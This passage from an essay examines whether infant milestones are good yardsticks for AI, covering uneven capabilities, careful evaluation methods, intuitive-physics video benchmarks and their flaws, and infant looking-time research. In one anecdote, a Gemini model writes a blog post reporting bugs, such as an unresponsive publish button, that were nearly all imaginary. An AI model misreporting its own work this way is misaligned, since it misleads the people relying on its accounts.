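- **Bodies.** Some work needs hands, or decades of experience of using them.

None of these follows the age at which a child learns something. AI had trouble both with counting how many times two lines cross, which people learn early in life, and with grant management, which they learn late.

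In a 2026 post, Toner applied the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. She argued that if AI had progressed smoothly from mouse to chimp to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate, it would have met the many definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, some serious people think AGI has already arrived, and others think it is a decade or more away. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone one means and explaining why it would matter. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could speed up progress enormously, and AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, which could therefore keep running without them.

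### Misleading in both directions

Someone who pictures intelligence as a ladder will take an AI's failure on an infant test to mean that it is near the bottom and has yet to gain any of the higher abilities. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, has warned against this kind of comfort. He was unconvinced that AGI was close, but he thought it would be a mistake to conclude that catastrophic risk was therefore small. A system with a language model's mix of strengths and weaknesses could become very powerful in some domains while staying far below people in others. He suggested asking which capabilities would make a system dangerous, rather than whether it had reached a human level overall.

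An AI system's failure on a hidden-object test is a reason to worry less about hacking only if systems that can break into computer networks pass such tests more often than systems that cannot. Decades of observation show which abilities go together in children, but researchers have to establish this separately for AI, and the answer may change when developers change how they train their models.

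Infant tests are just as unreliable when a system passes them. A five-month-old who expects a hidden box to stay put will normally learn to walk, talk and look after toys. A video prediction model could pass every test of hidden objects and still be unable to add two numbers, because its developers trained it only on video. A language model could pass because its developers had trained it on similar questions. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala (2025) said that if AI companies fixed the particular failures he listed, later success on those problems would be "zero evidence" that AGI was within reach.

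People make the same mistake when they assume that an AI with an advanced skill must also have a simpler one. Toner described an online experiment in which a Gemini model sold some merchandise and wrote a blog post about the experience. In the post, the model reported technical bugs, including an unresponsive publish button. Nearly all of the bugs were imaginary, and the model had failed to click in the right place.

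### Whether some basics are needed anyway

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that abilities are uneven but denies that this matters in the long run. It compares the objection to denying that a machine could be larger than a person because size might mean height, weight or volume. Chimps may still beat people at a few mental tasks, but people can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the Moon, and chimps survive because people let them. If AI keeps improving, its remaining weaknesses may eventually no longer protect anyone. Kenny Easwaran, a professor who helped refine the argument, expects even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb. He thinks this would make a catastrophe look "weirder" but wouldn't rule it out.

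That reply supports a rough overall scale, but it gives little support to infant yardsticks in particular. If weaknesses can stop mattering, failing an infant test might be one of the first to do so.

A better defence of the yardsticks starts from Sotala's examples. He gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves, though an online solver had found a solution in 15. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and Claude later had her touch the object as though she were still wearing the jacket. Keeping track of the object in this story is close to what infant researchers test when they study whether babies know where a hidden thing is. Sotala argued that such failures were informative because they were surprising. He thought a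 model trained on so much else ought to have worked these things out, and that if it had not, it might be unable to handle anything truly new.

His evidence has held up less well than his argument. When he first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. After readers responded, he lowered his confidence that newer reasoning models would leave the picture unchanged, from about 70% to at most 30%. By April 2026, according to Metz, many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. Still, the form of the argument is sound. A simple failure deserves attention when it suggests that a system cannot generalise, whether the task is one that babies or ten-year-olds master.

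The strongest reply is that advanced skills may still depend on basic ones, even if machines acquire them in a different order. A factory can make a roof before anyone digs the foundations, but the house needs both. Moravec believed something like this about people, writing that deliberate reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by this much older" knowledge of how to perceive and move. Narayanan takes up the point and suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the rest. If so, a machine might do well on narrow problems in any order but still get stuck on open-ended work, such as law or scientific research, until it acquired the basic skills infants have.

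Narayanan wrote this in January 2026, ten months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that a system can get much further in advanced mathematics than a reader of his essay would have expected. It does not settle the matter for open-ended work such as law, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line but cannot check a legal argument that way. But Narayanan himself gives another explanation for why models struggle with law, which is that they cannot write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on each. If that is the obstacle, teaching a model about hidden objects will not make it a better lawyer, though it might if what the model lacks is an infant's understanding of the world.

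### Babies, animals and other alien intelligences

People often describe language models as alien intelligences. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that psychologists have long studied two kinds of alien intelligence, babies and animals. Researchers in those fields spend years learning to design control experiments, which rule out other explanations of what they see. Mitchell thinks AI researchers have not generally adopted the same discipline.

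Her essay describes three problems that can arise without it. A model may have seen the test questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model may also fail when a detail that should not matter is changed. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. And a system can be right for the wrong reason. One neural network that classified skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

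A further problem is that tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions. A bar exam is designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet. Infant tests of object permanence are designed for subjects who cannot have read the research on it, but a language model may well have done so.

Mitchell set out the remedy more fully in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025). She credits the developmental psychologist Michael Frank with the comparison between testing children and meeting aliens. Her advice comes down to six habits:

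1. Notice the urge to see human traits in other minds. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run controls that could prove it wrong.
3. Vary the test to see whether the ability survives.
4. Be curious about how the subject arrives at its answers.
5. Ask whether a subject that fails lacks the ability or is just unable to show it, as with infants who do not search under Piaget's cloth.
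6. Study the mistakes, and publish disappointing results.

The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces, is her example of what happens without proper controls.

Mitchell's account of infant research also gives a reason to be wary of the milestones themselves. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced only in the helping scene, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original team disputed this. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. An AI benchmark based on the 2007 result would have tested machines for a preference that infants may not have.

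Treating an infant ability as a score to beat can mislead even when the ability is real. François Chollet designed ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, around the concepts in Spelke's theory of core knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on one set of these puzzles. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other models simpler puzzles of the same kind and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One model found a pattern in the numbers that stood for colours, which people looking at the coloured puzzle could not see.

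Comparing AI with a child also encourages people to think of it as an individual mind that is growing up. Mitchell argues that such metaphors influence policy: people who see AI as a tool may want rules like those for medical devices, while people who see it as an agent that might go rogue may want limits on the computing power used to train it. Comparing AI with an infant inclines people towards the second view before they have any test results.

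### What better experiments leave open

Good controls can show what a system can do, but someone still has to decide which abilities to test. One option is to use the milestones from infant research, which come with a theory of which abilities others build on. Another is to use Toner's milestones, each of which is tied to a consequence for the world. Mitchell's six habits give no basis for choosing between them. Erdil adds that comparisons with the brain, though imperfect, may be the only information available about tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. Anyone who discards every human milestone needs another basis for forecasting.

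Careful work also takes time. The dispute over the helpful puppet lasted 17 years, while AI companies replace their models within months. Mitchell complains that people dismiss negative results about AI because they expect the next model to do better, which makes it hard to do science at all. She has a point, but time is less of an obstacle with machines than with babies. A researcher who has built a good set of controls can run it thousands of times on each new model in a day.

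A more awkward problem for Mitchell is that scepticism about tests can lead people to underestimate AI. Her write-up of the keynote quotes a warning that success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, would not show that AI reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The warning was logically fair, but within a year Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and people who had taken the contest results as a sign of what was coming would have been better prepared than those who had set them aside. Mitchell's own method allows for underestimation. When her group showed models the ARC-style puzzles as images, the models did badly, but in some cases they stated the right rule and failed only because they had misjudged something simple, such as the size of the grid.

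## What the intuitive physics benchmarks found

Video benchmarks of intuitive physics have the longest record of any infant-based test of AI. In 2025, a video prediction model scored 98% on IntPhys, the first large benchmark of this kind. The same model scored 54% on its successor, IntPhys 2, which was released later that year and on which chance is 50%. The score fell partly because the new videos were harder and partly because the first benchmark had a flaw, which researchers did not report until November 2026.

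### Scoring a set of four

Riochet and colleagues divided IntPhys into three blocks, which test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity. The test has 12,960 clips, half of which show impossible events, according to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020). Half of the impossible events happen in plain sight and are fairly easy to detect, while the rest happen behind a screen. Another 15,000 films, used for training, show a system how objects normally behave and include no impossible events.

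The clips come in sets of four, and each possible clip is paired with an impossible one that begins the same way. The table shows one set from the permanence block, with invented surprise scores.

| Film | Objects before the screen rises | Objects after it drops | Event | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one | one | possible | 0.30 |
| B | one | two | impossible | 0.42 |
| C | two | two | possible | 0.50 |
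| D | two | one | impossible | 0.56 |

Paired scoring subtracts the possible film's score from the score of the matching impossible film. Films A and B give 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, and films C and D give 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06. Both differences are positive, so the model gets both pairs right and scores 100%.

Single-film scoring is harder because the researcher has to choose one cutoff and call every film above it impossible. No cutoff works for all four films, because C is possible but scores higher than B, which is impossible. C scores higher because it has more in it to predict. The best cutoff, anywhere between 0.30 and 0.42, gets three films right, so the same model with the same errors now scores 75%.

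IntPhys also has an official relative score, which compares the two impossible films of a set with the two possible ones. In the example, the impossible films total 0.98 and the possible ones 0.80, so the model gets the set right. It would still get the set right if film D had scored only 0.48, but it would get the pair C and D wrong. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Meta's V-JEPA scored 100% on the relative score and 95% on pairs.

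### Early models with objects built in

Riochet and colleagues trained two neural networks of their own on the films of possible events. The networks learned to predict later frames as semantic masks, which label each pixel with the kind of thing it belongs to. The 2020 follow-up did better, mainly on events behind a screen, but it still struggled when an object jumped from one place to another while out of view. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) found that researchers often cited IntPhys but had proposed only two solutions to it.

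ADEPT, an early system, was built by a team that included Elizabeth Spelke. As Xu and Cai describe it, ADEPT represents each object coarsely and uses probabilistic physics to infer what should happen to it. The team compared the system's measure of surprise with people's judgments of the same events. ADEPT's design is close to the idea that infants have something like a video game's physics engine, and programmers supplied much of ADEPT's engine.

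PLATO, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, learned more for itself. It acquired its physical expectations from videos, but it also received masks that picked out the separate objects, and it kept a separate description of each object. "Flat" models, which used a single description for the whole scene, did much worse, and the researchers concluded that learning physical concepts depended on representing objects. They also released a test set called Physical Concepts, which others still use.

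Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues created InfLevel in the same year. The team included Gary Marcus and Renée Baillargeon, who ran the rotating-screen experiment. InfLevel covers continuity, solidity and gravity, and some of its films show real objects. The team took models trained to recognise actions and measured how far the impossible films differed from the models' usual input. According to Bordes and colleagues, this produced no evidence of understanding.

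Video models still do poorly on tests of solidity and gravity. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested a range of them on 1,116 continuity pairs, 450 solidity pairs and 1,182 gravity pairs from InfLevel. The best model reached 81% on continuity, but no model scored higher on solidity or gravity than it might have by guessing.

Results from ADEPT and PLATO suggested that a system needs some built-in notion of an object before it can learn physics from video, much as infants do according to the theory of core knowledge. V-JEPA tested whether a system does need one.

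### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA starts with no notion of objects. It consists of an encoder, which turns video into features, and a predictor, which fills in features that are missing. A training step works roughly as follows:

1. The training program hides large blocks of a video, usually for its full length.
2. The encoder turns the visible remainder into features.
3. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the video with nothing hidden.
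4. The predictor uses the visible features to predict what the target encoder produced for the hidden blocks.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and predictor to make the error smaller.

The program calculates this error in the same way as the surprise score, but for hidden blocks instead of future frames.

There is an easy way to cheat. If the encoder gave every video the same features, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the program does not adjust the target encoder directly. Its weights, the numbers that training changes, follow those of the main encoder as a slow average:

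new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × current encoder weights

Here α is a number a little below 1, so the target changes gradually.

Suppose a small ball rolls across a lawn, goes out of sight and fails to reappear. A model that predicts pixels also makes errors on thousands of blades of grass, and these can outweigh the error from the missing ball. V-JEPA can learn features that leave out the exact details of the grass but keep the ball, because it can predict the ball's position.

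Garrido and colleagues found that the exact training task mattered surprisingly little. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks had lowered V-JEPA's score on recognising actions by about 20 points, but it lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5. Hiding the end of each video as well, which is closer to what the physics test requires, made the results slightly worse. The kind of video mattered more. A model trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored near chance, while one trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, did best.

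### What V-JEPA achieved

Without training on the tests, V-JEPA picked the impossible film in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above chance, as did the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers avoided concluding that pixel predictors or language models could never pass these tests.

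They also ran 20 untrained copies of V-JEPA with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about physics, so if it scores above 50%, the films contain some superficial clue. The table compares these copies with a somewhat smaller trained V-JEPA, and includes only the cases where training made a statistically significant difference.

| Benchmark | Expectation | Trained | Untrained |
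|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no significant difference to V-JEPA's performance on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. Infants show an expectation of solidity before one of support, but V-JEPA was nearly perfect at support and no better than an untrained network at solidity. This result fits the argument that machines do not acquire abilities in the same order as children.

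Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, but InfLevel's solidity and gravity films require information from an earlier event to judge what is possible later. Collisions may also be too rare in its training videos, or too quick for its frame sampling rate. Or a learner may have to push things around to find out how they interact.

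On IntPhys's private test films, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. Both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen, and tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of hidden event. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics through general-purpose learning, without hard-wired core knowledge. That conclusion depends heavily on IntPhys, where V-JEPA's score was by far the highest.

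### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because they thought V-JEPA had nearly solved the first version. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long. Of these, 60 are for calibration, 1,012 are for the main test and 344 are for a held-out test.

The benchmark covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). Something goes out of view in every scene. The camera stays still in some scenes and moves in others, where an object may disappear only because the camera has turned away. The scenes have realistic lighting and shadows, and objects tend to stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

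| | What it predicts or produces | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | text | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | text | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
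| Cosmos-4B | pixels, in compressed form | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

Cosmos scored 85% on the first IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2, even though Bordes and colleagues classify it as a pixel predictor. It predicts a compressed code from which another network can rebuild the image. VideoMAEv2's weak result may therefore have more to do with that model than with predicting pixels. VideoMAEv2 learned to fill in gaps in videos, whereas Cosmos learned to predict what comes next.

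The language models' scores also depended on how the researchers ran the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 64% on the easiest scenes, and it did better when told to answer yes or no than 1 or 0. Most of the language models did worse when given more frames, although extra frames should have made the events easier to follow.

### How fair the comparison with humans was

Bordes and colleagues tested people and models differently. Each person first watched ten practice videos of physically possible events, then rated one video at a time from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each video, and the majority decided the human answer. The language models could not take in ten videos at once, so they received more detailed instructions instead of practice videos.

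Individuals may do noticeably worse than the human score of 96.4%, because majority voting raises accuracy. If three people are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 96% of the time.

The models had a different advantage, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column, except on the held-out test, where they ran each model once. Picking the best run inflates a score even when a model is guessing. With 506 pairs in the main test, the best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would average about 54%, which is what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. The real runs were not independent, so the true boost was probably smaller. But when Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested a V-JEPA 2 of the same size without using the test itself to pick the best run, it scored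 53.8% instead of 57.5%, and 53.8% is within the range expected from guessing.

The video prediction models also had an advantage because researchers could compare their errors on the two films of a pair, while the people had to judge each film on its own. When Bordes and colleagues scored the models on single films, the results came even closer to 50%.

None of this accounts for a gap of about 40 points, but it does mean that little can be concluded from the differences among the models, most of which are only a few points.

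### A flaw in the first IntPhys

In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed that the 98% score needed to be re-examined. The fall from 98% to 54% may therefore not mean, as it appears to, that the model mastered simple scenes and then failed at realistic ones.

The impossible films in IntPhys are made by cutting up possible ones and joining the pieces differently. Each original film has its own faint visual noise, a difference of one or two shades of grey on a scale of 255, so the noise changes at the join. In films with a screen, this can happen seconds before the screen drops and reveals that an object is missing.

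Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector to test how much this revealed. It finds the frame where the two films of a pair first differ and picks the film whose still background changes more at that point. The detector doesn't model objects or motion, yet it got 99.8% of the 6,480 pairs right. They then repaired the films so that only the physical event differed. Wherever a pixel in the impossible film was within three shades of its counterpart in the possible film, they replaced it with that counterpart.

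| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM, a new Meta model | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, largest version | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |

The comparison does not include the V-JEPA model that scored 98%, so it is unclear how much of that score would remain under the same test. Untrained networks scored about 51% on IntPhys, which suggested that the films had no superficial clues, but it seems that a network has to learn from video before it responds to this one.

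Still, guessing does not explain the repaired scores, since with this many pairs it would almost always score within about a point of 50%. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 scored 83% on continuity and 72% on permanence, though only 53% on shape constancy. The flaw also doesn't affect Garrido and colleagues' results on GRASP and InfLevel. The evidence still supports the claim that a system can learn intuitive physics without a built-in concept of objects, but only some of it.

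### What the fall does and does not show

The huge version of V-JEPA 2 appeared to drop 30 points from the first IntPhys to the second, from 87% to 57%. The repair alone removes 18 points of that drop. Harder films would have to explain the remaining 12 or so (somewhat more without the best-run scoring).

Camera movement doesn't seem to explain the poor results, since the models did about as badly when the camera stayed still, and both versions of V-JEPA did slightly better when it moved. Limited memory is a more plausible explanation. These models usually process 16 to 32 frames at a time. If an object stays hidden for longer than that, the frames that showed it have dropped out of the model's input by the time it should reappear. The model would then fail even if it had learned that hidden objects persist. A fair test would use the same scenes and vary only how long the object stays hidden.

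The fall shows that V-JEPA's high score did not reflect an expectation about objects that works in any setting, the kind infants seem to have. The model may still have such an expectation in short, simple scenes. Language models were near chance on both versions, so we can learn almost nothing about them from the fall.

A high score on IntPhys 2 would not settle whether a model understands physics. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.3% on the benchmark's pairs using image models never trained on video. The method turns each frame into features, treats the sequence of frames as a path, and measures how irregular the path is, for example how sharply it turns and how unevenly it speeds up. In each pair, it labels the film with the more irregular path as impossible.

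This method keeps no record of a hidden object. Internò and colleagues say that the link between irregular paths and impossible events is purely statistical, and they do not argue that the image models represent physics. Their measure rose and fell with a signal in human brain recordings that tracks how many objects a person is holding in mind. But while the objects were behind the screen, the period that matters most for a test of object permanence, the human signal stayed high and the model's measure dropped towards zero. Other researchers have looked inside models to see what information they keep about a hidden object.

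Xu and Cai checked for another way that models might succeed for the wrong reason. A surprise score averages errors over the whole picture, so a model can get a pair right because of errors in a corner where nothing impossible happened. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and scored only those patches. For one V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs from Physical Concepts (28.7%). In 19 of those pairs, only the whole-picture score was right.

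That model was at an early stage of training, and by the end the methods agreed on about 89% of pairs. The choice of method can still change which model scores higher. On continuity, another model trained on children's head-camera video fell from about 80% to 54% when only the relevant patches counted, while a larger model trained on ordinary videos rose from 68% to 73%.

### The 2026 scores

The newest multimodal language models do much better on IntPhys 2 than the best language model in the original study, which scored 55.6%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. Both scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tests the models itself (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Both models judged one film at a time, which is harder than comparing pairs.

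Video prediction models have not made the same progress. The ones Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested on IntPhys 2 all scored between 47% and 54%, even with paired scoring.

Language models are now more than 20 points ahead of video models on the benchmark that LeCun's former colleagues at Meta designed, the opposite of what his argument predicts. He could reply that the video models are far smaller and have short memories. He could also reply that a language model might have trained on the main test, because the test and its answers have been public since 2025. The held-out test provides a way to check for such training, because Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* keeps its answers private and is the only way to get a score.

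### Adding sound

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduced IntPhys-X, in which a system has to combine sight and sound. Each question gives either a silent video and two sound recordings or a sound recording and two silent videos, and the system has to pick the option that comes from the same event. For example, it might see a drumstick strike twice and have to choose between a recording of two strikes and one of three.

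Five tasks concern a single event: the number of impacts, their timing, the size of the object, its material and where the sound comes from. In three others, the system must first learn from a short clip which sound goes with which action. The table gives results on computer-generated clips, which people watched at 30 frames per second.

| Task | What the system must match or work out | Humans | Best model |
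|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Number of impacts | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Sync | Timing of impacts | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Size | Larger objects sound lower | 89.9% | 65.8% |
| Material | What the object is made of | 96.6% | 58.5% |
| Localization | Position of the sound | 94.5% | 52.6% |
| Simon | Which tone goes with which light | 90.3% | 66.1% |
| Random Walk | Where two characters end up after a series of hops | 84.7% | 60.9% |
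| 3-Cups | Which cup hides the ball after a series of swaps | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Some of these gaps have simple causes. Several models accept only one audio channel, which removes the left-right difference that the localization task depends on. Many also receive only a few video frames per second. When people watched at two frames per second, their timing score fell from 95% to 72%.

On questions about material, Gemini-4 Argon scored 79% on real recordings but 58.5% on computer-generated clips that differed only in material. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that the model recalls how familiar objects usually sound instead of working out the material from the clip.

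In 3-Cups, the system is told about a series of swaps it can't see and has to say where the ball ends up. No model beat chance. Random Walk only requires counting each character's hops, but 3-Cups requires tracking the hidden ball through every swap, because the order matters. This is much more than anyone has shown an infant can do, and the human scores come from people who could follow the task's instructions. Failing 3-Cups is therefore evidence that a system is limited in tracking hidden events, but not that it lacks an ability infants have.

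Villar-Corrales and colleagues tried to find out why their model, AVJ-WM, failed. Forgetting did not seem to be the main reason. When a scene returned after 48 seconds of unrelated footage, earlier exposure to it still reduced the model's prediction error by about 8%. In the three tasks that require learning new sounds, however, the model retained the sounds but not which action each one went with, so it tended to predict any sound from earlier in the clip.

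## Whether a score on an infant test shows the ability it is named for

Because of the flaw in IntPhys, a model could do well on a test of object permanence by detecting a change in image noise. Psychologists have long had a similar worry about tests of infants. Babies look longer when a screen seems to swing through a box, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to expecting the box to be there. If so, it was already uncertain what the test measured when researchers adapted it for machines.

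### The familiarity objection

Bogartz and colleagues offered the most detailed alternative explanation of the rotating-screen experiment. Infants tend to prefer a familiar sight while they are still taking it in, and a new one once they have finished. An infant in the 1985 experiment who was still taking in the screen's 180-degree swing would therefore prefer the impossible event, because it repeated that swing.

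They wrote looking time as a sum. It starts from a general level *L*. The effect of a change in the screen's swing since familiarisation is *S*, which counts as +*S* if the swing has changed and −*S* if it has not. The effect of a change in whether a box is present, *B*, works the same way. *P* is the effect of impossibility, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. For the infants of 1985, this gives:

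- impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*
- difference: 2*P* − 2*S*

The difference is positive if infants react to impossibility, which makes *P* positive. But it is also positive if *P* is zero and *S* is negative because infants prefer the swing they already know. Infants would therefore look longer at the impossible event under either explanation.

To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants aged about five and a half months to different events, including the possible one, in which the screen stops at the box. For infants who know this shorter swing, the difference becomes 2*P* + 2*S*. A preference for the familiar would now make them look longer at the possible event, while surprise would still make them look longer at the impossible one. The researchers found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times and impossibility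 did not. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this account predicts.

Other critics object to the violation-of-expectation method as a whole. The psychologist Marshall Haith suggested that infants feel little more than a vague unease at odd events and have no idea what makes the events odd. Paulus (2022) argued that psychologists should stop using the method, but Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it as an important tool that thousands of studies had used.

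### The controls that answer it

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, give a long defence of the method. Baillargeon ran the original experiment, and the review openly favours the view that infants have real expectations. Even so, it accepts that longer looking at an impossible event is never enough by itself. Researchers also need control conditions, which the review divides into three kinds:

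- **Keep the eye-catching feature and remove the violation.** Nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave two items to one puppet than when she gave one to each of two puppets. Perhaps the lopsided result was just more interesting to look at. But when the puppets no longer moved or talked, infants looked equally at both results.
- **Test a simpler expectation.** Perhaps infants expect similar puppets to own similar numbers of things, whether or not anyone shares them out. But when the person only lifted covers off items that were already there, infants again looked equally.
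- **Change the meaning of the event.** Six-month-olds were surprised when a box vanished from behind a screen if they knew it could not move by itself, but not if they had seen it do so.

Margoni and colleagues give several replies to the familiarity objection. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, the three-and-a-half-month-olds who got used to the screen quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never got used to it looked equally at the possible and impossible events. Bogartz and colleagues' account predicts the reverse, because the slower infants had more left to take in. Other experiments have no familiarisation. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed up, but not when the hand kept hold of it.

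Another experiment counts against the idea that infants look longer out of vague unease. Infants of five and a half months watched a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a high window without appearing in the window. They looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. The difference disappeared when the experimenters first showed them two tall rabbits, which suggested how the trick worked. An odd event should cause unease whether or not infants have seen both rabbits, unless they are trying to explain it.

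### What the pooled evidence supports

Familiarity could still affect looking times even if infants also have expectations. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, measured both effects in 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. They measured the effect of expectation as how much longer infants looked at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and the effect of novelty as how much longer they looked at an expected but visually new event than at the last familiar one.

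The two effects were about the same size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly two seconds of extra looking each. Infants who got used to the display faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to the unexpected event. Older infants reacted less to the unexpected event, but the reaction to novelty did not differ significantly with age. If longer looking were only a response to novelty, the same factors should have predicted both effects.

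One statistical check suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, though another check did not. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the expectation effect to between 0.17 and 0.23, which is still clearly above zero. But most of the pooled studies tested expectations about people and other agents, and the pool did not include the rotating-screen experiments. The analysis therefore supports the method in general more than it supports any particular claim about hidden objects.

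There is still some doubt about whether infants under one expect a hidden object to persist. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* describes an experiment that measured the size of infants' pupils instead of how long they looked. It found that 18-month-olds expected a hidden object to still be there, but it found no evidence of this at 10 months, well after the age when looking tests first detect object permanence. The 10-month-olds may have had the expectation without showing it in their pupils. Overall, there is good evidence that infants' looking partly reflects what they expect, but the age at which they first expect a hidden object to persist is less certain than a table of milestones suggests.

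If looking times follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.29 means that an infant looks longer at the unexpected event roughly 60% of the time. An infant scored on each pair of events separately, as researchers score video models, would do only a little better than chance. Looking time is a noisy measure, so experimenters average it over many infants to detect an expectation. Margoni and colleagues add that the method shows only whether infants have an expectation. A looking difference twice as large does not mean that the event was twice as surprising. Infant studies therefore do not provide a score on IntPhys that a model could match or beat.

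### What a model's surprise responds to

A video model's prediction error can be interpreted in the same two ways as an infant's looking time. An object that jumps across the screen breaks a rule about objects, but it also moves in an unusual way. A model could make a large error because of the movement alone.

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate a model's understanding of physics from its sensitivity to the statistics of motion. They flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turned them upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the motion. A left-right flip also preserves the physics, since a ball can roll left as easily as right. Turning a video upside down makes things fall upwards, and playing it backwards can make them move in ways that momentum does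 not allow.

On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as if it had learned about gravity and inertia. Its prediction error rose when films were turned upside down or reversed, but not when they were flipped left to right. On IntPhys, the results were the other way round. A reversed film of a ball rolling steadily along the ground may still look possible, which could explain why some reversed films didn't raise the error. But physics can't explain why the left-right flips raised it, so V-JEPA's error on IntPhys must partly reflect something else.

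Xie and Alanwar (2026) found a similar result in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* when they ran V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks in which viewers had marked the moments that surprised them. The model's error rose and fell with the amount of movement in the picture and did not pick out those moments.

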